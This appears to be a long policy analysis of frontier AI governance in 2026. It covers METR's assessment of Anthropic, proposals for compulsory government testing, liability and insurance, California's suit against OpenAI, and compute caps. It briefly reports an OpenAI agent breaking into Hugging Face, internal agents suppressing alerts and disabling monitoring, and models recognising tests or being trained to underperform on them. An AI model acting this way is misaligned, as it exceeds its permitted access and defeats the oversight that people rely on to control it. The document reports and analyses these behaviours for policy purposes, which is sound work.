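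METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

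California's ban on false statements would probably not have caught this, because Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate. The fault was leaving out the company's doubt, and nobody could have discovered that without reading the private version. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so the timing alone doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

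Anthropic could redact any information from the assessment that wasn't already public. METR had to leave out evidence such as estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the company down, so readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redaction categories in the October announcement are narrower, but how much more METR can publish will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets them.

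Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason when the aim is to slow a race, but it also lets a company withhold the most important evidence. Amodei proposed in November that companies disclose serious incidents publicly but share the sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. If the same rule applied to METR's evidence, regulators could see the full version and check METR's reasoning without the details reaching rivals.

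Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Any compute cap would need that kind of audit. Bot Mutiny lists the dropped check among several details about the process that METR disclosed. The disclosure is useful because readers at least know which check is missing.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

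Amodei supports his plan with a precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, finds the model familiar. But Karpf argues that bank supervisors are only there because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of severe fines. The differences are considerable:

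| | METR at Anthropic | Supervisors at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The company invited them | The law requires it |
| What they can see | What the company agrees to show | The records they demand |
| What they publish | Findings, minus redactions | Very little, since examinations are confidential |
| What can follow a bad finding | Publicity | Orders, fines, removal of executives |

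Redactions are a bigger problem for an AI evaluator than confidentiality is for a bank supervisor. Bank supervisors can keep their findings secret and still be effective because they can order a bank to change. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so it can apply pressure only by publishing its findings, and Anthropic controls part of what METR publishes.

Banking history supports Karpf's claim that supervisors need powers, but also suggests that powers aren't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 supervisory warnings outstanding, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses or acted forcefully enough on the ones they did find.

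Amodei's position is closer to Karpf's than the dispute suggests. In September, Amodei was already calling on governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment. By November he wanted embedded evaluators written into legislation, along with government power to block a release or even an internal training run. He asked for a defined administrative process so that officials could not use this power arbitrarily or in secret. Such a law would address Karpf's objection about penalties, but not his complaint that an AI company is shaping the rules for its own industry.

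### Independence and secrecy

Karpf also expects evaluators to lose their independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator doing the same work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one, and that matching the pay with money from the company's backers would create a different conflict of interest. METR's assessment gives his worry some support. One member of the team had been discussing a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

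SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, thinks the ties between METR and AI companies go deeper. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants. He also thinks it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

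Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. But Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, whereas METR takes no fees from Anthropic. METR does need access from Anthropic, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

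METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey in the report had too few respondents, and questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR wider access later in the year, so the criticism has not led the company to exclude METR so far. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a more damaging report, and only a legal right of access would remove that risk.

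In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress barred audit firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if one of the firm's auditors had taken a top financial post there within the past year. Similar rules for AI evaluators could address the job offers, though they would shrink an already small pool of experts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests let a second team check the first team's results, so the public depends less on the first team's independence.

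Giving outsiders access also creates more places where someone could steal a company's secrets. Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026. In March they stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has spent more on security since (METR 2026).

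To limit what any one person knows, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR, 2026). These limits are especially important because METR has worked with several competing developers, and a leak from one developer's project could help the others go faster.

Models can also escape from an outsider's computers. After Claude reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic set security requirements for external evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Strict requirements favour large evaluators that can afford them. Evaluators can avoid some of that expense by working in Anthropic's offices on its laptops, but a company that owns the laptops may be able to see what its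 evaluators are looking at.

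## Government testing before release and liability after harm

To encourage a company to be careful, a government can require permission before a product is released, as it does for new drugs and aircraft, or allow the release and make the company pay for any harm, as it does for most products. For a frontier AI developer, permission would depend on government tests of each new model, and payment for harm would usually follow a lawsuit.

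The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the standard comparison in 1984. It turns on four conditions:

| | Permission works better when | Payment works better when |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Money can't make up for it | Victims can recover with compensation |
| Ability to pay | The harm exceeds what the company owns | The company can pay in full |
| Information | Officials can learn enough to judge the risk | Only the company can judge it |
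| Proof | Victims can rarely trace the cause | The cause is easy to prove |

Making developers pay for harm works well when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, because the customer knows what went wrong, the loss is modest and the developer can cover it. It works poorly if someone uses a model to help start a pandemic. The damage could cost more than any company owns, people who died couldn't collect compensation, and survivors might never learn which tools the attacker used. Requiring permission before release is difficult because a developer knows far more about its model than officials do. Governments test models to try to narrow that gap.

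Requiring government permission before release can also do more than liability to discourage developers from racing. In Qi's model, a well-chosen minimum standard worked better than a tax on harm, because the tax still left a reward for being first.

### From submission to decision

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for compulsory testing eight days apart. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) announced a plan to turn the existing state laws into a national framework, strengthen CAISI and prepare society for attacks. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a regime like the one for aircraft. The plans agree on much of the process but part at the end of it:

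1. Submission. The law has to define which models need testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page that accompanies the essay, proposes models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer must also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. OpenAI would cover "the most capable frontier models" and left the threshold open.
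2. Testing. Both companies want tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. OpenAI would give the job to CAISI. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects.
3. Repair. The tester reports what it found, and the developer can add safeguards or limit who gets the model.
4. Decision. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer decides whether to release. Under Amodei's, the government could block the release, or reverse it if the danger came to light later.

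Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations — not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). A developer could release its model after a deadline even if CAISI hadn't finished testing it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reads the blueprint closely and concludes that the testing requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If the agency had too few staff to keep up, models would be released before their tests were finished.

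Mowshowitz is less troubled by the lack of a veto. He expects that if CAISI found something alarming enough, the national security agencies would step in with or without a specific power to do so, and the developers would cooperate. That is plausible for a model that can plainly shut down a power grid, but less so when a worrying result is open to dispute, because a company with a release date then has the most reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

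OpenAI has since asked for more, but has not clearly accepted a veto. In July, Lehane wrote that CAISI should help prevent harm before it occurs, instead of leaving safety mainly to accountability afterwards. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A top executive also endorsed compulsory safety reviews by third parties (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But "gates" could mean either that models must be evaluated before release or that they must pass the evaluation. The June blueprint already included compulsory evaluation, so the gates would be a real change only if models had to pass.

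In November Amodei went further, proposing that the government's power over releases extend to training and internal use. Stanton reports that Amodei also wants developers to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The July attack is a good argument for this, since it began during a test inside OpenAI.

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Any such threshold also needs to specify a probability, because almost any powerful tool could conceivably contribute to 50 deaths. A regulator would approve very few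 models if it blocked them over a one-in-a-million chance of such harm, and would rarely block any if it waited until the harm was nearly certain.

### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs because they are also essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets written safety standards. The FAA can still ground the aircraft afterwards.

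The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a regulator needs that second power. The FAA certified it in 2017, two crashed within five months of each other, and 346 people died. The FAA then grounded the type for 20 months. It had missed the fault in the flight-control software involved in both crashes, partly because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. Boeing later admitted that employees had deceived FAA officials about the software.

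An AI regulator would be even more dependent on the companies. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its test methods with the developers it tests. Khan calls this a choice, since the government could acquire the access, methods and talent it lacks and run the evaluations alone. She thinks government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because they would have only about five frontier developers to cover.

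Aircraft are also easier to test than AI models. Engineers have a century of accidents to learn from and broadly agree on what counts as failure. A wing's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. A test flight puts few outsiders in danger, which is no longer true of testing AI agents.

Amodei expects the comparison with aircraft to fail for a different reason. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Governments might then need stricter measures than he proposes, but he doesn't want them to adopt these before the danger is clear.

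### What governments can already do

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model's availability or order the company to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, roughly 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

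A developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. It must, however, notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how much the Commission could do about an incident like the one in July.

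No US agency has comparable powers. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and can't forbid a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up checks before release, but Khan notes that these are voluntary too. Lehane complained in July that officials were testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks although the rules for those tests were not finished. He asked for a process that every company could expect to work the same way each time.

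The government can still restrict releases informally. In June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer's access because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). A large company that needs the government's goodwill can't easily refuse such a request. No statute specified the grounds for rejecting a customer or gave rejected customers a way to appeal.

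Congress came close to legislating in the autumn. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, for mandatory independent evaluation both before developers use a model internally and before they sell it, and for states to stay free to go further.

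By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That week, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his own bill for mandatory safety reviews. A Republican objection blocked it, while two of his other bills passed (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote only if no senator objects, so the blocked bill is little evidence of how many senators oppose mandatory reviews. Warner can still seek an ordinary vote, but ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators.

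The Democrats who take over Congress in January have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be ready to work with them because they have seen the consequences of inaction. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

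### Negligence and the problem of proof

Liability needs no new agency, because courts already apply it. Victims usually claim negligence, which means they have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Under a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, which is an expected harm of $50 million a year. Better monitoring would cost $15 million a year and halve the chance, preventing $25 million of expected harm. A developer that doesn't buy the monitoring is negligent under this test.

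Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody can give them the 1 in 1,000. They tend to ask what a reasonable company would have done, which is a problem in a race because every rival may be skipping the same precaution. Hand addressed this problem in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. A whole industry can be careless, so a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors don't monitor their models either.

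Causation is the greater obstacle for the worst harms. A victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Suppose a terrorist releases a pathogen after consulting a model, two textbooks, a search engine and a friend with a biology degree. The victims would need to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the model from helping, and that the attack would then have failed because the terrorist could not have found the same help elsewhere. The developer could also argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause. That defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the crime, which is hard to deny if it tests its models for this danger.

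Difficulty proving what caused a harm reduces the incentive to be careful, even if courts decide every case correctly. If victims can prove the cause in only one case out of four, the developer in the example expects to pay $12.5 million a year instead of $50 million. Monitoring then saves it $6.25 million, less than the $15 million that monitoring costs. To restore part of the incentive, a law could require developers to keep logs of how people use their models, and courts could assume that any logs a company deleted would have counted against it.

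Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault but doesn't think it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives don't line up. The example supports their view, even under the assumption made so far that the developer can pay the full $50 billion.

### Insurers as regulators

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause is "judgment-proof" beyond the value of its assets. If the developer in the example has only $20 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that in an accident, so it would behave as if the accident would cause only $20 billion in harm. Compulsory insurance is a possible remedy, because an insurer that has to pay for all the harm will set a premium that reflects the full risk.

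The basic premium is the expected harm, here $50 million a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. Leaving those out, the $15 million precaution looks like this to the developer:

| Developer's position | Expected yearly cost of an accident | Saving from the precaution | Worth $15 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay for everything | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
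| Fully insured, and the premium reflects its precautions | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Fully insured at a fixed premium | $50 million | Nothing | No |

The last row is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for accidents. Insurance therefore makes a developer safer only if the insurer watches it closely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases where insurers did and did not do this. Some insurers audited companies, enforced their own safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Others charged too little to win customers, encouraged superficial compliance, or helped customers hide information to avoid liability.

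Trout concludes that insurance is most useful for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers punish a company for products that fail them, so the market already gives companies some reason to prevent those failures, but much less reason to prevent harm to strangers. Trout also gives several reasons why AI developers would take too little care on their own, including the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders in a young industry. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster.

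He doesn't expect the insurance market to fix this by itself, and a broad requirement to buy insurance could make things worse because insurers would compete for routine business and exclude catastrophes. He instead proposes a narrow requirement, covering only catastrophic risks and encouraging the major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, since it would then be checking itself.

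A shared insurer has no competitor to undercut, so it has less reason to charge too little. A mutual would also give rival developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. Competition law would require strict limits on what the rivals could learn from the mutual, as it does with shared auditors.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. Operators of American reactors must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each has a stake in the safety of even the worst-run plant. But the law caps what they owe, so victims or taxpayers would bear part of the cost of the largest accidents. Similarly, an insurer that could pay only $16 billion would not give the developer in the example a full incentive to prevent harm.

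This insurance would also be hard to price. If the chance of the $50 billion accident could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the right premium could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million a year. Premiums can change as evidence accumulates, which Trout counts as an advantage of insurance, but much of the best evidence about catastrophes would arrive too late. Near misses such as the July attack can provide earlier evidence if companies report them.

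Trout and Amodei disagree on which liability rule should apply. Trout thinks insurance works best with no-fault liability, where the developer pays whether or not it was careless, or with a rule that holds only one party responsible. The insurer then has to estimate only the size of the risk, not what a jury might consider reasonable. Amodei's rule is gentler on careful companies, but it leaves victims uncompensated when a catastrophe happens despite reasonable care. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund his research.

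### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His main claims are that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety, and that it became a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In law, a public nuisance is something that unreasonably endangers or disturbs the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

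Causation is usually difficult to prove, but it should be fairly easy to show in this case because OpenAI itself announced that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. Limited damage is another usual difficulty. The attack did little, so a claim for compensation would not have been worth much, but a nuisance claim can rest on the danger to the public. If Bonta wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI develops its models, which would make liability work partly like permission. The conditions would not apply to OpenAI's rivals.

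Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment requiring paint companies to pay to deal with lead paint in old houses, because they had promoted it for home use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that such policy problems were for legislators and regulators to solve. Bonta is suing in California, where the precedent is more favorable, but building an unsafe model is very different from selling lead paint.

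OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found. He said OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to rivals is as weak a defence to negligence here as it was for the tugboat owners. It is a stronger argument for addressing the problem with a general rule instead of a lawsuit against one company.

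Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If such disclosures become evidence in court, other developers may publish less, which is a good reason for laws to require incident reports.

### Objections to a power to block

Most of the objections concern permission, because a regulator can use it against a company that has harmed nobody.

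Khan raises the most practical objection, that the science isn't ready. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, two of the main dangers in OpenAI's blueprint. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Defining such terms can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

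Even a fairly good test can fail more safe models than dangerous ones when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 50 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also fails 10 percent of the safe ones. It fails 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so only about a third of the models that fail are dangerous. Five dangerous models pass. If the regulator tests the 140 failures again with a different method that is just as accurate, about 50 fail a second time, and 81 percent of those are dangerous. But the second round also clears four or five more dangerous models. Retesting helps only if the two tests make different mistakes, and a dangerous model that recognises tests could pass both. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay also worried that developers might train models to do badly on any test that could cancel their release.

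Amodei takes seriously the argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control. Both problems were serious in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic decided to start with disclosure, and in 2025 it supported the California and New York laws. He believes the dangers have since become clear enough to regulate, and gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

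That answer is convincing for cyberattacks, because testers can check whether a model breaks into a practice network. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because testers have to infer what a model would do in circumstances they can't reproduce. A law could therefore let officials block models for cyber and perhaps biological risks first, and require only reports on other risks until testing methods improve. Anthropic itself suggests that policymakers could start with lighter regulation and adapt it later.

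A government could also use the power to block models for political ends. A president might approve a friendly company's model in a week and hold up a critic's for a year. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report to it informally, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Mowshowitz also worries that an administration might enforce a federal law selectively or not at all. Dean Ball, a policy analyst he quotes, preferred OpenAI's version partly for this reason. Ball thinks mostly open testing by a civilian agency is less likely to turn into a licensing system than the classified process in Trump's order.

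Amodei's safeguards are a limited list of dangers and a set procedure. Officials could block a model only for cyber, biological, loss-of-control or automated-research risks, not because they disliked the company's politics or the model's opinions. American law already supplies much of the procedure. Agencies making binding rules generally have to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, and courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out, even though the process also protects a regulator from drifting towards the views of the companies it oversees.

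Officials approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one without a law allowing the government to block a release, so refusing to pass such a law doesn't prevent political interference. A statutory procedure can't stop a determined president from pressuring a company in private, but it would at least give the company a basis for a court challenge.

Delaying a model's release has real drawbacks. At the eightfold annual growth Todd reported for the leading companies, revenue rises by about 19 percent a month. Lehane adds that the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids need the best models quickly to stay ahead of attackers. A rule that applies to every developer hurts each of them less than waiting alone would, because their rivals have to wait too. Regulators can also give trusted defenders early access while testing continues.

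A deadline limits the delay but can lead to unsafe approvals. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration had approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed the data. For AI, the important choice is whether a developer can release a model when time runs out. OpenAI's version allows this. A law could instead allow one extension if testers have already found a serious problem, and fund enough testers that they rarely need an extension.

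Another objection is that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. When Amodei published his essay in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf notes that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion to investors as it asked for regulation. Fixed compliance costs also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier.

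Size thresholds postpone the cost of regulation until a company grows. Under Anthropic's proposal, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt, however large its model. The spending threshold is meant to cover well-funded companies that have yet to sell much. But a small company could still build a dangerous model, and a growing one would face the whole cost at once when it crossed the threshold. The government could reduce that cost by paying for the tests itself. Unlike paperwork, a power to block releases would affect the leading companies first, because they have the most capable models. Anthropic's proposal would give officials that power over its own products and tie penalties to worldwide revenue, so the largest companies would pay the most.

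Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, objects to the whole idea. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, he finds a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence so off-putting that he would rather take the risk and trust people to work things out: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." His argument applies even if the danger is large. If AI becomes part of how people think, learn and argue, a state that decides which models they may use has some control over their minds, and better test methods or fairer procedures would not remove that control.

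One reply to Thompson is that the proposals regulate a handful of companies and four kinds of catastrophe, and leave people free to ask a model what they like. Another is that he is accepting a risk on everyone's behalf. Most defenders of liberty accept limits on what one person may do to another, and someone who dies in a pandemic loses their freedom too. Amodei shares some of Thompson's fear of the state. In the same essay where he calls for a power to block, he warns that governments could use AI for mass surveillance, or command armies of drones that would obey unlawful orders.

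Liability suits Thompson's view better, since it lets anyone release a model without asking permission first. It can't replace permission for harms that nobody could pay for, but it can cover all smaller harms, so officials would have less to decide in advance. Thompson's objection also applies much more strongly to officials who approve customers one at a time, under no published standard, than to a regulator that applies the same safety test to every developer.

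## Limits on the pace of development

A developer could pass every safety test required to release its models and still improve them faster than banks, hospitals and legislators can prepare for them. Limits on pace restrict how quickly better models can follow, and they can apply even if nobody has found anything wrong with the latest one.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts these limits into three types:

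- Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that developers put into improving AI.
- Safety gates stop a developer from going further until it meets a safety standard.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period.

Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, thinks a sustainable slowdown would combine all three in sequence.

He argues that slowing AI down is different from imposing safety requirements on it, because safety requirements address what a model might do, while limits on pace give everyone else more time to adjust. Network defenders may still be fixing the flaws that one model found when an equally capable model becomes available for anyone to download. Congress may take longer to pass a bill than developers take to build another generation of models. More time would help with both problems even if developers' safety practices stayed the same.

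People can therefore support one without the other. Some want strict rules on rogue agents but see no need to slow progress. Others dislike safety regulation but might accept a slower pace, because society could then adapt with less government intervention. Leicht thinks even enthusiasts for fast progress have a reason to accept a moderate limit. If AI advances faster than politicians can cope with, they may shut down a developer or two, ban new models or take control of the industry, and a limit could prevent that.

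The distinction is clear for input limits and speed limits but less clear for safety gates, which slow a developer by imposing the kind of requirement that Leicht says pacing doesn't need.

### How a compute cap works

According to Leicht, input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and easy to agree to. Two members of the AI Futures Project have worked out how one might operate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want a company to account for all its compute and then move some of it away from capabilities research:

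1. Logging. The company records every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. If an AI agent started the job, the record identifies the agent.
2. Classifying. Staff and AI models sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. The company also converts its different chips into a common unit, so that an hour on a fast chip counts for more than an hour on a slow one.
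3. Publishing. The company publishes the share of compute that each activity takes, perhaps every two weeks. It adds an estimate of the error and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. Auditing. An outside auditor checks the figures.
5. Applying the cap. The company moves compute to other uses until the share for capabilities research is within the limit.

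Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 identical chips and uses 64 percent of them for capabilities research. The percentage comes from Larsen and Dean's example and does not describe a real company. A 15 percent cap reduces the number of research chips from 640,000 to 150,000 and frees 490,000. If the developer divides those in roughly the proportions that Larsen and Dean show, the result looks like this:

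| Use | Chips before the cap | Chips after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 150,000 |
| Serving customers | 210,000 | 550,000 |
| Detecting misuse | 40,000 | 115,000 |
| Safety and other research that adds little capability | 40,000 | 115,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Customers get more than twice as many chips, which could mean lower prices or looser limits on use. The developer can earn money from those chips, so a cap costs it less than switching them off would. In the second row, about 20,000 of the original 210,000 chips in Larsen and Dean's example produce answers that the company later uses for training. Larsen and Dean count this as capabilities work too, which brings the starting share for capabilities to 66 percent.

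A percentage cap becomes looser as a company grows. If the developer doubled its chips every year, 15 percent of them would come to 640,000 again after about 25 months. A percentage cap also preserves the leader's advantage, because a rival with 200,000 chips could use only 30,000 for research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests fixing the limit at zero or at 10 percent of the compute spending at the end of 2026. Either limit would stop the allowance from growing, but the 10 percent limit would still favour whoever was spending the most then.

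How much a company would lose from a limit also depends on what it does well. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving users, and adds that cynics might attribute this to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A developer whose main strength is research would lose more.

Capabilities research is hard to define, as Larsen and Dean admit. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, from the same group, proposed avoiding the need for a definition by setting minimum shares of compute for other activities, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave 5 percent for everything else. Research would count towards the 25 percent only if the company published its code and outputs, with limited exceptions. A company that passed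 off capabilities research as safety work would therefore be sharing it with its rivals. This should discourage cheating, but could speed up the rivals if a company cheated anyway.

### Checking the figures

An auditor has to check that a company uses its known chips as it claims and isn't hiding any others. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every limit on pace depends on both checks, including limits that don't mention compute. A company could break a ban on large training runs, for example, by using chips the auditor doesn't know about.

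Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the developer in the example could report 150,000 research chips and actually use 210,000. That would weaken the cap a good deal, but 210,000 is still far below the original 640,000.

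Companies can also exceed a cap without anyone lying. Many projects help both safety and capabilities, and a team that is short of chips has a reason to emphasise the safety benefits. Work done on outside computers can also go uncounted. Larsen and Dean want companies to report the figures in documents that carry penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California already requires and later in financial reports. A chief executive who could be liable for a wrong figure would have good reason to check it.

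There is little experience with checking how AI companies divide their compute. METR planned to do this at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment. The disclosures could be useful even before any cap exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint at intermediate levels of risk lasts only if firms cannot hide cheating for long. With reports every two weeks, rivals would quickly see that a company had moved compute into research, but not what the research had achieved.

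### How much time a cap would buy

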